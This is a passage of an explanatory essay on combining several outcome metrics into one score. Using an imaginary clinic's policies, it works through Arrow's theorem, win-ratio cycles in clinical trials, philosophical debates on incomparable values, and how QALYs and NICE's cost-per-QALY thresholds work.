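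Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) take up that challenge in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Abel was also one of the researchers behind the theorem, and the paper doesn't dispute it. Abel and colleagues argue that designers who write down a single reward force their goal to satisfy the axioms, often without asking whether it should. Completeness excludes goals that involve incomparable values, and the paper gives happiness and justice as a possible example. Independence excludes some attitudes to risk, as in Allais's case. Abel and colleagues want researchers to consider other ways of describing goals, without abandoning rewards. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also accepts the theorem on its own terms.

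So the disagreement is about whether real goals satisfy the axioms, and mathematics can't settle it. If a clinic's committee has agreed on weights, a scalar reward captures everything the committee cares about. Vamplew and colleagues give a practical reason to keep the metrics separate even then. If the committee changes the weights, a program that receives only the total may have to learn again because it can't identify which outcome produced that total. It could adapt much faster if it received all three numbers.

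### Using only the rankings

A committee that can't agree on weights might hope to avoid them. It could treat the order of the policies on each metric as a ballot and ignore how far apart they are.

| Metric | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | A | C | D | B |
| Independence | B | A | D | C |
| Wishes followed | C | B | D | A |

Majority rule, the obvious method, ranks one option above another if it does better on most outcomes, but this can produce a cycle. A beats C on survival and independence, C beats B on survival and wishes, and B beats A on independence and wishes. This violates transitivity, so no set of scores can represent the ranking. The French philosopher Condorcet described this paradox for elections in the eighteenth century. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds the same kind of cycle when benchmark metrics rank AI models.

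Awarding points for rank avoids cycles, but adding an option nobody would choose can change how the other policies rank, even though their results stay the same. If a policy gets 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third, then A, B and C have 5 points each and D has 3. Suppose we add a policy E with results of 50, 10 and 10, which nobody would choose because A dominates it. E comes second on survival and last on the other two metrics. With five policies, a first place earns 4 points, so A now has 8 points while B and C have 7 each.

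Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of this type has some such defect. Arrow's theorem is about voters, but it applies equally to metrics. With at least three policies and at least two metrics, no rule that uses only the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and transitive overall ranking, whatever the metrics' rankings are.
- If every metric ranks one policy above another, so does the overall ranking.
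- The overall order of two policies depends only on how the metrics rank those two. (Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is a different condition from the independence axiom.)
- No single metric decides the order of every pair on which it has a strict preference.

Majority rule fails the first condition, and points for rank fail the third. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) describes the theorem as a proof that only a dictatorship can satisfy all the conditions except the one that rules out dictatorship. The lexicographic ordering that puts survival first is a dictatorship in this sense, because the other metrics matter only when two policies tie on survival.

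One option is to use a rule that doesn't work for every possible set of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* draws on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, who showed in 1966 that majority rule gives a transitive ranking if the voters' rankings are similar enough. With three metrics, for example, it is enough that any three policies include one that no metric ranks last of the three. The clinic's metrics don't meet this condition, since A, B and C each come last of the three on one metric. Other clinics' metrics might meet it, but a clinic can't know that before it has seen its results.

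### Counting wins in clinical trials

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a treatment affects several outcomes. A heart trial may record deaths, strokes and hospital stays. Researchers have usually combined these by measuring the time until each patient's first event of any kind. A hospital stay then counts as much as a death, and a death after a hospital stay isn't counted. In one trial of the heart-failure drug empagliflozin, this method left out about three in ten cardiovascular deaths.

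Weights would address the problem, but trial designers found them hard to agree on. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) gives this difficulty as one reason for developing the *win ratio*, a method that only requires ranking the outcomes by importance. Researchers compare every patient on the new treatment with every patient in the control group. If either patient in a pair died while researchers were following both, the one who lived longer wins. If neither died, the one who stayed out of hospital longer wins. Otherwise the pair is a tie. The win ratio is the number of wins for the new treatment divided by the number of losses. A trial of a new way to replace heart valves had 179 patients in each group, which made 32,041 pairs. The new treatment won about 58% of them and lost about 31%, for a win ratio of 1.87.

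The win ratio can produce cycles too. *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small invented example with three treatments and three results for each, which could be years of survival.

| Treatment | Years of survival | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

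X beats Y in five of the nine pairs, Y beats Z in five, and Z beats X in five. Each win ratio is 5/4, so the treatments form a cycle in which each appears better than the next. The cycle arises because the method counts wins and ignores their size. A patient who lived nine years beats one who lived eight and one who lived a single year, and both wins count the same. The cycle can't come from a conflict between outcomes, because the example has only one. A comparison of averages uses the size of each difference and can't produce a cycle.

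Cycles also occur in real data. Demler and Demler (2023), in *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio*, found one among the four groups of a trial with 25,371 participants, even though they compared only the time until death. The differences between the groups were tiny, so this cycle could be due to chance. But cycles like the one in the invented example come from the underlying distributions, so a larger trial wouldn't remove them.

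Doctors sometimes have to infer how a new drug compares with a placebo. If a standard treatment already exists, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers test the new drug against the standard one. The inference can fail if the comparisons form a cycle, in which the new drug beats the standard drug and the standard drug beats the placebo, but the placebo beats the new drug. *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out* (Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes, 2026) gives a test for ruling this out. There can be no cycle if the probability that a patient on the new drug does better than one on the standard drug, multiplied by the probability that a patient on the standard drug does better than one on the placebo, is at least 1/2.

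The test was applied to dabigatran, a newer drug for preventing strokes, and warfarin, the older standard. The last treatment in the chain was the care patients received before warfarin. For all patients, the product was only about 0.43, so the test couldn't rule out a cycle. For women, it was about 0.55, which was enough to rule one out, assuming the results of the separate trials carry over to a common group of patients.

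The win ratio doesn't really avoid weights either. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, object that it weights every level of the hierarchy equally, so a win on a minor outcome adds as much to the total as a win on survival. Minor outcomes can then dominate the result because they settle more pairs. In a trial of empagliflozin with 530 patients, 69.5% of the pairs were tied on deaths and heart-failure events, so most of the comparisons depended on a symptom questionnaire. Wins exceeded losses by 14.9 percentage points, and the questionnaire accounted for 8.8 of those points.

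The opposite problem can also occur. Thomsen and colleagues imagine a trial in which every patient dies. The treated patients die slightly later than the others, but all of them have a severe complication that no untreated patient has. The win ratio favours the treatment because the small gain in survival decides every comparison between a treated and an untreated patient. Thomsen and colleagues recommend that researchers also examine each outcome separately.

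Some statisticians have responded by bringing weights back. *A Continuous-Weighted Win Ratio for Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2026) scores each pair of patients with a weighted average of their results on the separate outcomes. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026) addresses trials where the team agrees on ranking death first but not on the order of the other outcomes. The statistician considers every order that the team's agreement allows, which is similar to using the set of utility functions for an undecided committee.

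### Comparing one metric with another

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, but the clinic's table also shows how large the differences are. For example, A has 40 more survivors than B. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021) cites a 1976 proof by Keeney that averaging numerical ratings satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. An average can't produce a cycle, and adding policy E doesn't change how A compares with B.

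But taking an average assumes that a point on one scale is worth the same as a point on another, and the table's headcounts don't justify that assumption. Sen made a similar point about people, that knowing how much each person gains or loses does not by itself avoid Arrow's result. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that, on Sen's account, this limitation changes once one person's welfare can be compared with another's.

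The type of comparison also affects which policy wins. If the committee can compare gains, so that it knows how many more patients living independently would make up for one fewer survivor, it can use a weighted sum, and A, B or C will come first. If it can compare only levels, such as whether 20 extra survivors is a worse result than 35 extra patients whose wishes the staff follow, it can choose the policy whose worst result is the least bad. That policy is D if the committee takes the counts in the table at face value. In either case the committee has to compare one metric with another, which it had hoped to avoid by using only the rankings.

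## Are some options impossible to rank, or only hard to rank?

A committee can try to compare one metric with another and fail. Suppose a new ethics committee, which has not agreed that survival counts for most, spends months discussing policies A and B. Its members know every figure in the table, but they don't think either policy is better overall, and more study seems unlikely to help. A short argument suggests that A and B are not equally good, though the members might conclude that they are and toss a coin.

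### The small-improvement argument

Imagine a version of A that saves one more patient. Call it A+, with results of 61, 40 and 20. The argument goes like this:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good options must also be better than the other. Premise 2 holds because A+ dominates A. Premise 3 relies on the members' judgement. If they can't choose between A and B after months of discussion, one more survivor per 1,000 patients probably won't settle the choice. If A and B were exactly equal, the extra survivor would settle it. Under equal weights, for instance, A and B both score 120 and A+ scores 121.

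The philosopher Joseph Raz described someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published an earlier version of this argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, who later co-wrote the textbook on weighted sums.

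If the argument is sound, the completeness axiom fails for A and B. Philosophers explain such cases in five main ways, and not all of these philosophers accept the argument.

| Explanation | How A and B compare | Response to the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | No positive comparison of their overall value holds | Accepts it |
| Parity | A fourth relation holds, besides better, worse and equal | Accepts it, but denies that A and B are incomparable |
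| Vagueness | One is better or they are equal, but it is unsettled which | Denies that premises 1 and 3 are both true |
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Rejects premise 1, or premise 3 if A and B are in fact equal |
| Several permissible rankings | Reasonable people can rank them either way | Accepts it |

### Better in what respect?

The committee also has to be clear about the respect in which it is comparing the options. Chang argues in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection, that every comparison needs such a respect, called a *covering value*. One rod can be greater than another in length or in mass, but it can't simply be greater. Similarly, cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift. A covering value can have several parts. Philosophical talent, for example, includes originality and clarity of thought.

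Policy A is better for survival and B is better for independence, so the committee must be comparing them on something broader, such as how good each is as a policy for treating seriously ill patients. The covering value also determines which reasons count. In one of Chang's examples, the judge of a piano competition has to choose the more talented pianist, so the judge can't justify the choice by saying that the winner played the judge's favourite Chopin. Likewise, a manager who prefers B because it involves less paperwork hasn't shown that it is better for patients.

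Chang also argues that things can be comparable even if they are valuable in very different ways. She distinguishes *notable* examples of a value, which are outstanding, from *nominal* ones, which barely count. Mozart and Michelangelo are both notable examples of creative genius, and they are hard to rank. But Michelangelo clearly outranks a nominal example, a very bad composer whom *Parity of Value* (2007) calls Talentlessi. Both comparisons are between a composer and a sculptor, so the difference between music and sculpture alone can't explain why Mozart and Michelangelo are hard to rank.

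The same is true at the clinic. Suppose a policy F leads the staff to follow the wishes of 41 more patients but doesn't improve survival or independence. F beats B on wishes by 41 to 40, so B doesn't dominate F. But B also adds 20 survivors and 60 patients living independently, so hardly anyone would choose F. The committee can therefore compare some policies across the three metrics, but that doesn't show that it can compare A with B, where the gains and losses are both large.

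### Incomparable or on a par?

According to Raz, options like A and B are incomparable. The reasons for the two policies are of different kinds, and nothing guarantees that there is a fact about which reasons are weightier. Raz also thinks that refusing to compare can be part of what makes something valuable. For example, most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Raz's account, people can have this kind of relationship only if they believe that companionship and money can't be compared. Raz doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who chose money would be acting against reason.

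Chang objects that this view makes incomparability depend on social conventions, such as those of marriage. The view also doesn't apply well to medicine. A doctor can compare survival with independence and still be a good doctor, and patients compare them whenever they decide whether to have a risky operation.

If A and B are incomparable, no composite score can represent them correctly, because it must rank one above the other or rate them equal. The clinic could still use its metrics to rule out dominated policies. It couldn't justify choosing either A or B if a justified choice must be at least as good as every alternative. But both policies meet the economist Amartya Sen's weaker requirement, that no alternative is better.

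Chang agrees that neither policy is better and that they aren't equal, but she thinks they can still be comparable. They may be *on a par*, a fourth way for two things to compare. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, she describes her case for parity as an argument by elimination, so she has to rule out the other explanations.

Chang uses the *chaining argument* to rule out incomparability, and we can apply it to the clinic. If we remove survivors from policy A one at a time, after 40 steps its results are 20, 40 and 20. B dominates this reduced policy, so the two are certainly comparable. Chang's principle is that a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable options incomparable. If this is right, the reduced policy stays comparable with B as we put the survivors back one at a time, so A is comparable with B too.

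Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, suspects that this argument is a version of an ancient paradox. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. If "comparable" is vague, many small steps can add up to a real change. If it is precise, anyone who believes in incomparability will say that one of the steps makes the options incomparable. The objection is hard to answer because similar reasoning would also lead to the false conclusion that B is better than A. One survivor seems too few to stop B from being better, so B would stay better at every step.

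Parity is as much of a problem for a composite score as incomparability is, because one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. A clinic that believed in parity would need a separate verdict for options that are on a par. Chang thinks people can create a new reason to choose between such options by committing themselves to one of them. If the clinic committed itself to helping patients return home, for example, it would have a new reason to choose B.

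### Vague, or merely unknown?

John Broome argues that when options seem impossible to rank, the cause is always vagueness. In his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. The pure red is definitely redder than the orange and the purple definitely isn't, but it is unclear whether some of the colours in between are redder. Broome thinks "better" is vague in the same way.

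On one common account, a vague word has several admissible *sharpenings*, or precise meanings, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. Suppose the sharpenings of "better policy" include every survival weight from 0.3 to 0.5. Policy A beats B when that weight is above 1/3, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that A is better. The same holds for A+ and B, because the extra survivor in A+ lowers the threshold only to about 0.328. But the small-improvement argument has a false premise on every sharpening, because either A or B is better unless the weight is exactly 1/3, in which case they are equal and A+ is better than B.

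Broome once made the stronger claim that vagueness leaves no room for parity or incomparability. If B is held fixed and A has 20 survivors, B is definitely better. If A has 300, A is presumably definitely better. Someone who believes in parity or incomparability thinks that, for some numbers in between, definitely neither policy is better and they definitely aren't equal. But the edges of this range should be vague too. There should be a number of survivors under A, say 90, at which B is definitely not better than A but it is unclear whether A is better than B.

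Broome's *collapsing principle* implies that the zone can't have vague edges. Suppose one option is definitely not better than a second, but it is not definite that the second isn't better than the first. The principle then makes the second definitely better. The idea is that the 90-survivor version has an advantage, because only B is definitely not better than the other, and that this should be enough to make the 90-survivor version better. Since "better" is vague, Broome concluded that there is no such zone.

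Luke Elson found a counterexample to the collapsing principle. He would rather go on holiday to any large country than to any that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, and so definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, although he still finds it plausible in ordinary cases. Without a universal principle, he can't prove that parity and incomparability are impossible.

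Chang has a different objection to the vagueness view, in her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection. If a man is borderline bald, we can settle the question by deciding to call him bald. But someone who decides to call banking a better career than interior design still faces the question of how the careers compare. The same is true when less is at stake. A teacher who can't rank two very different finger paintings doesn't settle which is more beautiful by declaring a winner. Similarly, if the committee set the weight on survival at 0.4, a member could still sensibly ask whether 0.4 was right.

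That fits the ignorance view at least as well as it fits parity, because declaring a weight doesn't reveal the true one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Regan holds that of any two adequately described things, one is better or they are precisely equal. This view keeps the completeness axiom and can explain why the small-improvement argument is tempting. The extra survivor changes the ranking only if the true weight on survival is between about 0.328 and 0.333, and a member who doesn't know the true weight has little reason to expect it to fall in that narrow range.

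The view's weakness is that nobody can say what would make 0.34 the true weight instead of 0.32, or how to find out. Andersson and Herlitz similarly doubt that asking experts would tell us whether music is a higher art than sculpture.

The two views also give the clinic different advice. If "better" is vague, the clinic can rely on a ranking that holds for every admissible weight, but a ranking near the boundary is unsettled. If there is a true weight but it is unknown, the clinic should use its best estimate. For example, if it thinks every weight from 0.3 to 0.5 is equally likely, its best estimate is the average, 0.4. This gives A an expected lead of four points over B, so the clinic should choose A.

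### More than one reasonable ranking

Some philosophers defend complete rankings by arguing that, for every comparative in ordinary language, such as "better" or "taller", any two things it applies to can be ranked. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, reply with an imaginary society in which social standing depends only on ancestry. People stand higher than their descendants, and two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. If two people are unrelated, then neither stands higher and they aren't equal, and this isn't because anything is vague or unknown.

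Their own explanation starts with permissible rankings, which are those a person may reasonably have. One option is better than another if it comes higher in every permissible ranking. If permissible rankings differ on how A compares with B, neither is better and they aren't equal. Two committee members can then rank the policies differently without either being mistaken.

On this view, some hard choices are closer to having a winner than others. Hájek and Rabinowicz find it hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, and easier again to favour him over Schumann. If nearly all permissible rankings favour one option, they call it *almost better*. Suppose the clinic may use any survival weight from 0.3 to 0.5. Policy A beats B over about 83% of that range, and A+, which has one more survivor, beats B over about 86%. The extra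 survivor brings the policy slightly closer to being better than B, but doesn't make it better. The exact percentages aren't very meaningful, since they depend on how we count the rankings. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow rankings that are more reasonable to count for more.

A clinic that adopted this view could publish its range of weights and the share of the range that favours each policy. But it would have to be careful about making a series of changes that are each almost an improvement. Suppose there are three permissible rankings of four policies, P, Q, R and S:

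| Ranking | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | R | Q | P | S |
| Two | Q | P | S | R |
| Three | P | S | R | Q |

If the clinic changes from P to Q, then to R, then to S, two of the three rankings favour each change, but all three put S below P, so the clinic ends up worse off than when it started. Two-thirds is a low threshold for "almost", but Hájek and Rabinowicz prove that, with enough options, the same thing can happen when the share of rankings favouring each change is as close to 100% as we like.

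They developed the idea to solve a puzzle about populations, in which a series of apparent improvements leads from a population with excellent lives to a huge one with lives barely worth living. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the proposal a step forward, but argue that it avoids the conclusion that the huge population is better only "at great cost".

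The arithmetic can't show whether this explanation is better than one based on vagueness. Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that someone who prefers the vagueness explanation could use the same model and treat the permissible rankings as sharpenings, or ways of making a vague comparison precise.

### Does being undecided lead to losses?

Some philosophers object that people without a complete ranking are vulnerable to a *money pump*, a series of choices that each seem reasonable but together leave them worse off. Suppose the clinic has policy A+, and a consultant offers to replace it with B. Neither is better, so the clinic may accept. The consultant then offers to replace B with A, and the clinic may accept that too. It now has a worse policy than it started with and should be willing to pay a fee to get A+ back, after which the consultant can start again.

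One reply is that constantly switching defeats the purpose of choosing. Someone who changes careers every month won't succeed as a lawyer or a clarinettist, and a clinic that kept changing its policy would probably benefit little from any policy it tried. Another reply is that rational people can make a plan and stick to it, or look ahead and refuse a swap that will lead to a loss. Bradley also argues in *Pick the sugar* that people with incomplete preferences can still choose rationally over time.

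Chang accepts that people may end up worse off in this way. She thinks hard choices leave people free to change direction in life, even if they lose something by it. That seems reasonable for someone choosing a career, but less convincing for a clinic, where ending up with A instead of A+ means one more death in every thousand patients.

Broome argues that vagueness gives a better account of what went wrong. Changing from A+ to B is a mistake if the weight on survival is above 0.328, and changing from B to A is a mistake if it is below 0.333. Every possible weight meets at least one of these conditions, so the clinic has definitely made a mistake, even if neither change is definitely a mistake. Hájek and Rabinowicz can explain the case in a similar way, since no single permissible ranking favours both changes.

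Using cost to settle hard choices can cause problems too, because the clinic's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose A costs the least, B costs more and A+ costs the most, and the clinic chooses the cheaper policy whenever it can't rank two policies by their outcomes. It then prefers A to B and B to A+ on cost, but prefers A+ to A because A+ saves one more patient. If all three are available, the clinic might reject A because A+ is better, then choose B because it is cheaper than A+. But if A+ becomes unavailable, the clinic will choose A over B, even though it wasn't going to use A+.

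A clinic can avoid these problems by choosing a set of weights and using it every time, which is a good practical reason to have a composite score. But any reasonable weights would work equally well, so this isn't evidence that one set is correct.

### Hard choices with uncertain results

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raised a puzzle about hard choices that involve chance. Let B+ be policy B with one more survivor, so its results are 21, 60 and 40. The clinic must choose between two programmes before someone tosses a coin.

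| Programme | Policy on heads | Policy on tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | A+ | B+ |
| Y | B | A |

Programme X seems better because both programmes offer an even chance of an A-type or a B-type policy, but X always includes the extra survivor. Yet the committee knows that it won't prefer X's result after seeing the coin. On heads, the committee would be comparing A+ with B, and on tails B+ with A, and it can't rank either pair. The puzzle is called *opaque sweetening* because the chooser knows that one programme has an extra benefit but not which policy it will improve.

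Hare thinks we should choose the programme with the extra benefit. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) supports the same answer, using a rule that depends only on the chance of each kind of result, not on which side of the coin produces it. Other philosophers think either choice is reasonable. *Hard Choices Made Harder* argues that no theory of choice for people with incomplete preferences can meet every condition we would want it to.

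For a clinic using a range of weights, the case for X is strong. On average, X scores 41, 50 and 30, and Y scores 40, 50 and 30. X therefore scores higher overall under every set of weights that gives survival any weight. The committee doesn't have to compare A with B, because both programmes give them the same chances.

Even a little confidence that options are comparable might also seem enough to settle a hard choice. Suppose a member is 95% sure that policies A and B are incomparable, but thinks there is a 4% chance that A is better and a 1% chance that B is better by a similar amount. If they are incomparable, choosing A does no harm. If they are comparable, A is more likely to be the better choice. So the member should choose A.

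This argument works only if the member can also say how much better each policy might be. A 1% chance that B is better outweighs a 4% chance that A is better if B's advantage would be ten times as large. To judge that, the member has to compare the metrics, which was the original difficulty. The argument also assumes that nothing is at stake in the other 95% of cases. If Chang is right that a commitment can create a reason, a clinic that has committed itself to helping patients go home might have a reason to choose B even in those cases. Even if the argument succeeds, it tells the member what to choose without showing that the policies are comparable.

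### Why people refuse to trade one value for another

Some psychologists think people have no single mental scale of value. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people judge everyday options by whichever covering value is relevant at the time. In one of their examples, a university is choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of research influence) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. Walasek and Brown think no common value, such as academic quality, would let the university trade research against teaching. If it considers only these two candidates, it must choose either the better researcher or the better teacher.

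Walasek and Brown support this view by pointing out that people's choices are often inconsistent. For instance, people may reverse their preferences when they see the same options presented differently. This would be surprising if people consulted a fixed scale, but it makes sense if they rank options separately on each value and then have to combine the rankings. Walasek and Brown admit that it is difficult to prove that no universal scale exists.

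Their conclusion about the job seems too strong. Suppose one candidate has an h-index of 62 and a teaching score of 1, and another has 61 and 10. Almost any university that cares about both would choose the second, even though the first is the better researcher. As with the two flights to San Francisco, it could choose without an exact exchange rate between research and teaching. Inconsistent choices are also evidence only about how people choose, since someone who gives a different answer each time might be misjudging a question that has a correct answer.

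Sometimes people can't bring themselves to consider a trade-off at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a trade-off *taboo* if it exchanges something people hold sacred, such as a human life, for something ordinary, such as money. In one experiment, Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a boy or on the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even if he chose to save the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for taking a long time.

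These people were so sure the boy's life should come before the money that they found it offensive to hesitate, so they clearly didn't think the two were impossible to rank. A doctor who refuses even to consider selling a patient's records for $100 could be just as certain that confidentiality matters more.

Regret doesn't prove that options are incomparable either. The philosopher James Griffin points out that we can lose something irreplaceable even when we make the better choice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who prefers vanilla might choose two scoops of it over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. Doctors who choose policy A may regret that fewer patients can live at home, even if they are sure that A is better.

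People may also have good reasons for refusing to state an exchange rate. They may fear that putting a price on a life will make it easier for others to bargain over it. But a hospital with a fixed budget still has to decide which treatments to leave out.

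## How well does the QALY work as a single measure of health?

Treatments that compete for a health budget can have very different benefits. One drug may add months to the lives of cancer patients, while another relieves migraine without extending life. Health economists use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) to measure both benefits in one unit.

A year in full health counts as 1 QALY and being dead counts as 0. A year in poorer health usually counts as something in between. The total for a patient is

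QALYs = q₀ + q₁/(1 + r) + q₂/(1 + r)² + …

where q₀ is the patient's quality score in the first year, q₁ the score in the second, and so on. The discount rate r makes health in later years count for less.

Suppose a treatment raises a patient's score from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years. Without discounting, the gain is 0.2 × 5, or 1 QALY. A treatment that gives another patient two extra years at a score of 0.5 also gains 1 QALY. If each treatment costs £30,000 more than current care, each costs £30,000 per QALY.

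Discounting future health gains gives the two treatments different costs per QALY. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on what to fund, normally discounts at 3.5% a year. At that rate, the first treatment gains 0.93 QALYs, at about £32,100 per QALY. If the second patient would have lived for five years without treatment, the two extra years come later and gain only 0.83 QALYs, at about £36,200 per QALY.

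### Where the quality scores come from

NICE prefers the EQ-5D, a patient questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), the 1990 version has three possible answers to each question and the 2009 version has five. That makes 243 possible health states in the first version and 3,125 in the second.

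A *value set* converts each health state into a score. Patients describe their own health, but members of the general public judge how bad each state is.

One way to collect these judgements is the *time trade-off*. Researchers ask people to compare ten years in a given state, followed by death, with fewer years in full health. Someone who finds six healthy years exactly as good gives the state a score of 0.6. In the *standard gamble*, people instead compare ten years in the state with a treatment that either restores full health for ten years or kills them at once. The defendant faced the same kind of question when weighing a plea bargain against a trial. Someone who is indifferent when the treatment has a 60% chance of success also gives the state a score of 0.6.

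Some people would rather die immediately than spend ten years in a very bad state. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* describes how interviewers then add ten years of full health before the ten bad ones. If a person considers these twenty years as good as five healthy years, the bad state gets a score of −0.5, because 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5.

For the imaginary clinic, suppose every patient who benefits has five years to live, at a quality of 0.8 at home or 0.6 in a nursing home. Each extra survivor adds 3 QALYs, and each extra patient living independently adds 1 more. Per 1,000 patients, policy A gains 220 QALYs, C and D gain 140 each, and B gains 120. The committee couldn't choose between A and B, but A is clearly better by this measure. However, the EQ-5D has no question about whether staff follow a patient's wishes, so the third column of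 the table doesn't affect the totals. C and D therefore tie, even though staff follow the wishes of 25 more patients under C.

### Do QALYs match what people prefer?

*Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status* (Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein, 1980) shows that for QALYs to represent a person's preferences, the person must satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and three further conditions.

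| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Utility independence | Preferences between gambles over health don't depend on length of life, and preferences between gambles over length of life don't depend on health | Someone who would accept a 20% risk of death to cure back pain with ten years to live would accept the same risk with thirty |
| Constant proportional trade-off | A person would give up the same share of life for the same improvement in health, however long the life | Someone who would give up 2 years out of 10 would give up 6 out of 30 |
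| Risk neutrality over life years | A gamble over length of life is exactly as good as its average | Ten years for certain is as good as an even chance of five or fifteen |

Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997) proved in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality* that the third condition, risk neutrality over length of life, implies the other two if it holds in every health state and zero years are worth the same in all of them. With risk neutrality, the value of a life in a given state rises in a straight line with its length. The lines for different states start from the same point, because nobody cares what state they are in for zero years. If we set the value at that point to zero, the value of a life is its length multiplied by a score for the state, which is the QALY formula without discounting.

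Studies have generally found that people are not risk neutral about years of life, and Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that QALYs are at best an approximation. Discounting future years improves the approximation, because a certain number of years then scores higher than a gamble with the same average, which matches many people's preferences. At 3.5% a year, ten certain years count as 8.6, while an even chance of five or fifteen years counts as 8.3.

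Bleichrodt and Johannesson, in *The Validity of QALYs*, tested the other two conditions on 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam, using descriptions of back pain and rheumatism. Only 39 students gave up exactly the same share of life over ten years as over thirty, 23 satisfied utility independence exactly, and 10 satisfied both conditions. Students could also mark a range of answers where they found it hard to choose. Allowing for these ranges, up to 155 students satisfied the first of these conditions, 130 the second and 118 both. This test is generous because students who were less sure of their answers could pass more easily.

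The QALY also cannot represent some people's preferences about very poor health. In *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Australian adults as they compared imaginary lives. Almost half preferred some very poor state to immediate death, but wanted less time in it. Their turning points ranged from three months to two years. No single quality score can represent this preference, because a positive score means more time in the state is always better, while a negative score means immediate death is better than any time in it.

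Some interviewees also considered health and length of life separately instead of judging how good it would be to live that long in that state of health. According to *Not all respondents use a multiplicative utility function in choice experiments*, researchers who calculate scores from such choices have to assume that people multiply the two. If people don't, the scores may be wrong even before anyone uses them to compare treatments.

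A health service compares averages over many patients, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. For example, the review *Time trade-off* reports that scores often change with the number of years in the question, but not consistently up or down. A limit on how long people can endure a state is more worrying because the errors it causes always go in the same direction. A formula that leaves out this limit will overvalue drugs that keep patients alive for years in very poor health. Asking the general public may hide the problem. Weyler and Gandjour (2011) gave 159 people in Germany a description of depression, and those who had never experienced depression were less likely to set such a limit.

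### What NICE will pay for a QALY

NICE divides a treatment's extra cost by its extra QALYs and compares the result with a threshold. The threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for about twenty years and has been £25,000 to £35,000 since April 2026. NICE's committees also hear from patients and doctors before they decide.

The government, not NICE, chose the new figures. NICE (2025) said the aim was to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy, and expected to recommend three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a British research organisation, explains that the government announced the rise as part of a trade agreement. In return, the United States promised not to charge tariffs on British pharmaceutical exports for at least three years. OHE asks whether any evidence supported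 the new figures and whether higher spending on medicines will crowd out other care.

That second question matters even to someone who cares only about health. If the health service could gain two QALYs by spending £30,000 on nurses, spending it instead on a medicine that gains one QALY would leave patients worse off overall, even though the medicine meets the threshold.

NICE also accepts a higher price for some QALYs than for others. If a disease is severe enough, NICE multiplies the QALYs from treating it by 1.2 or 1.7. A disease qualifies for the lower weight if patients lose 12 to 18 future QALYs to it, and for the higher weight if they lose 18 or more. It can also qualify based on the proportion of future QALYs they lose, which helps older patients, who have fewer left to lose. Ultra-rare diseases have a separate threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, which the government's change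 did not affect.

| Type of treatment | Top of the range, per QALY before weighting |
|---|---|
| Standard | £35,000 |
| Severity weight of 1.2 | £42,000 |
| Severity weight of 1.7 | £59,500 |
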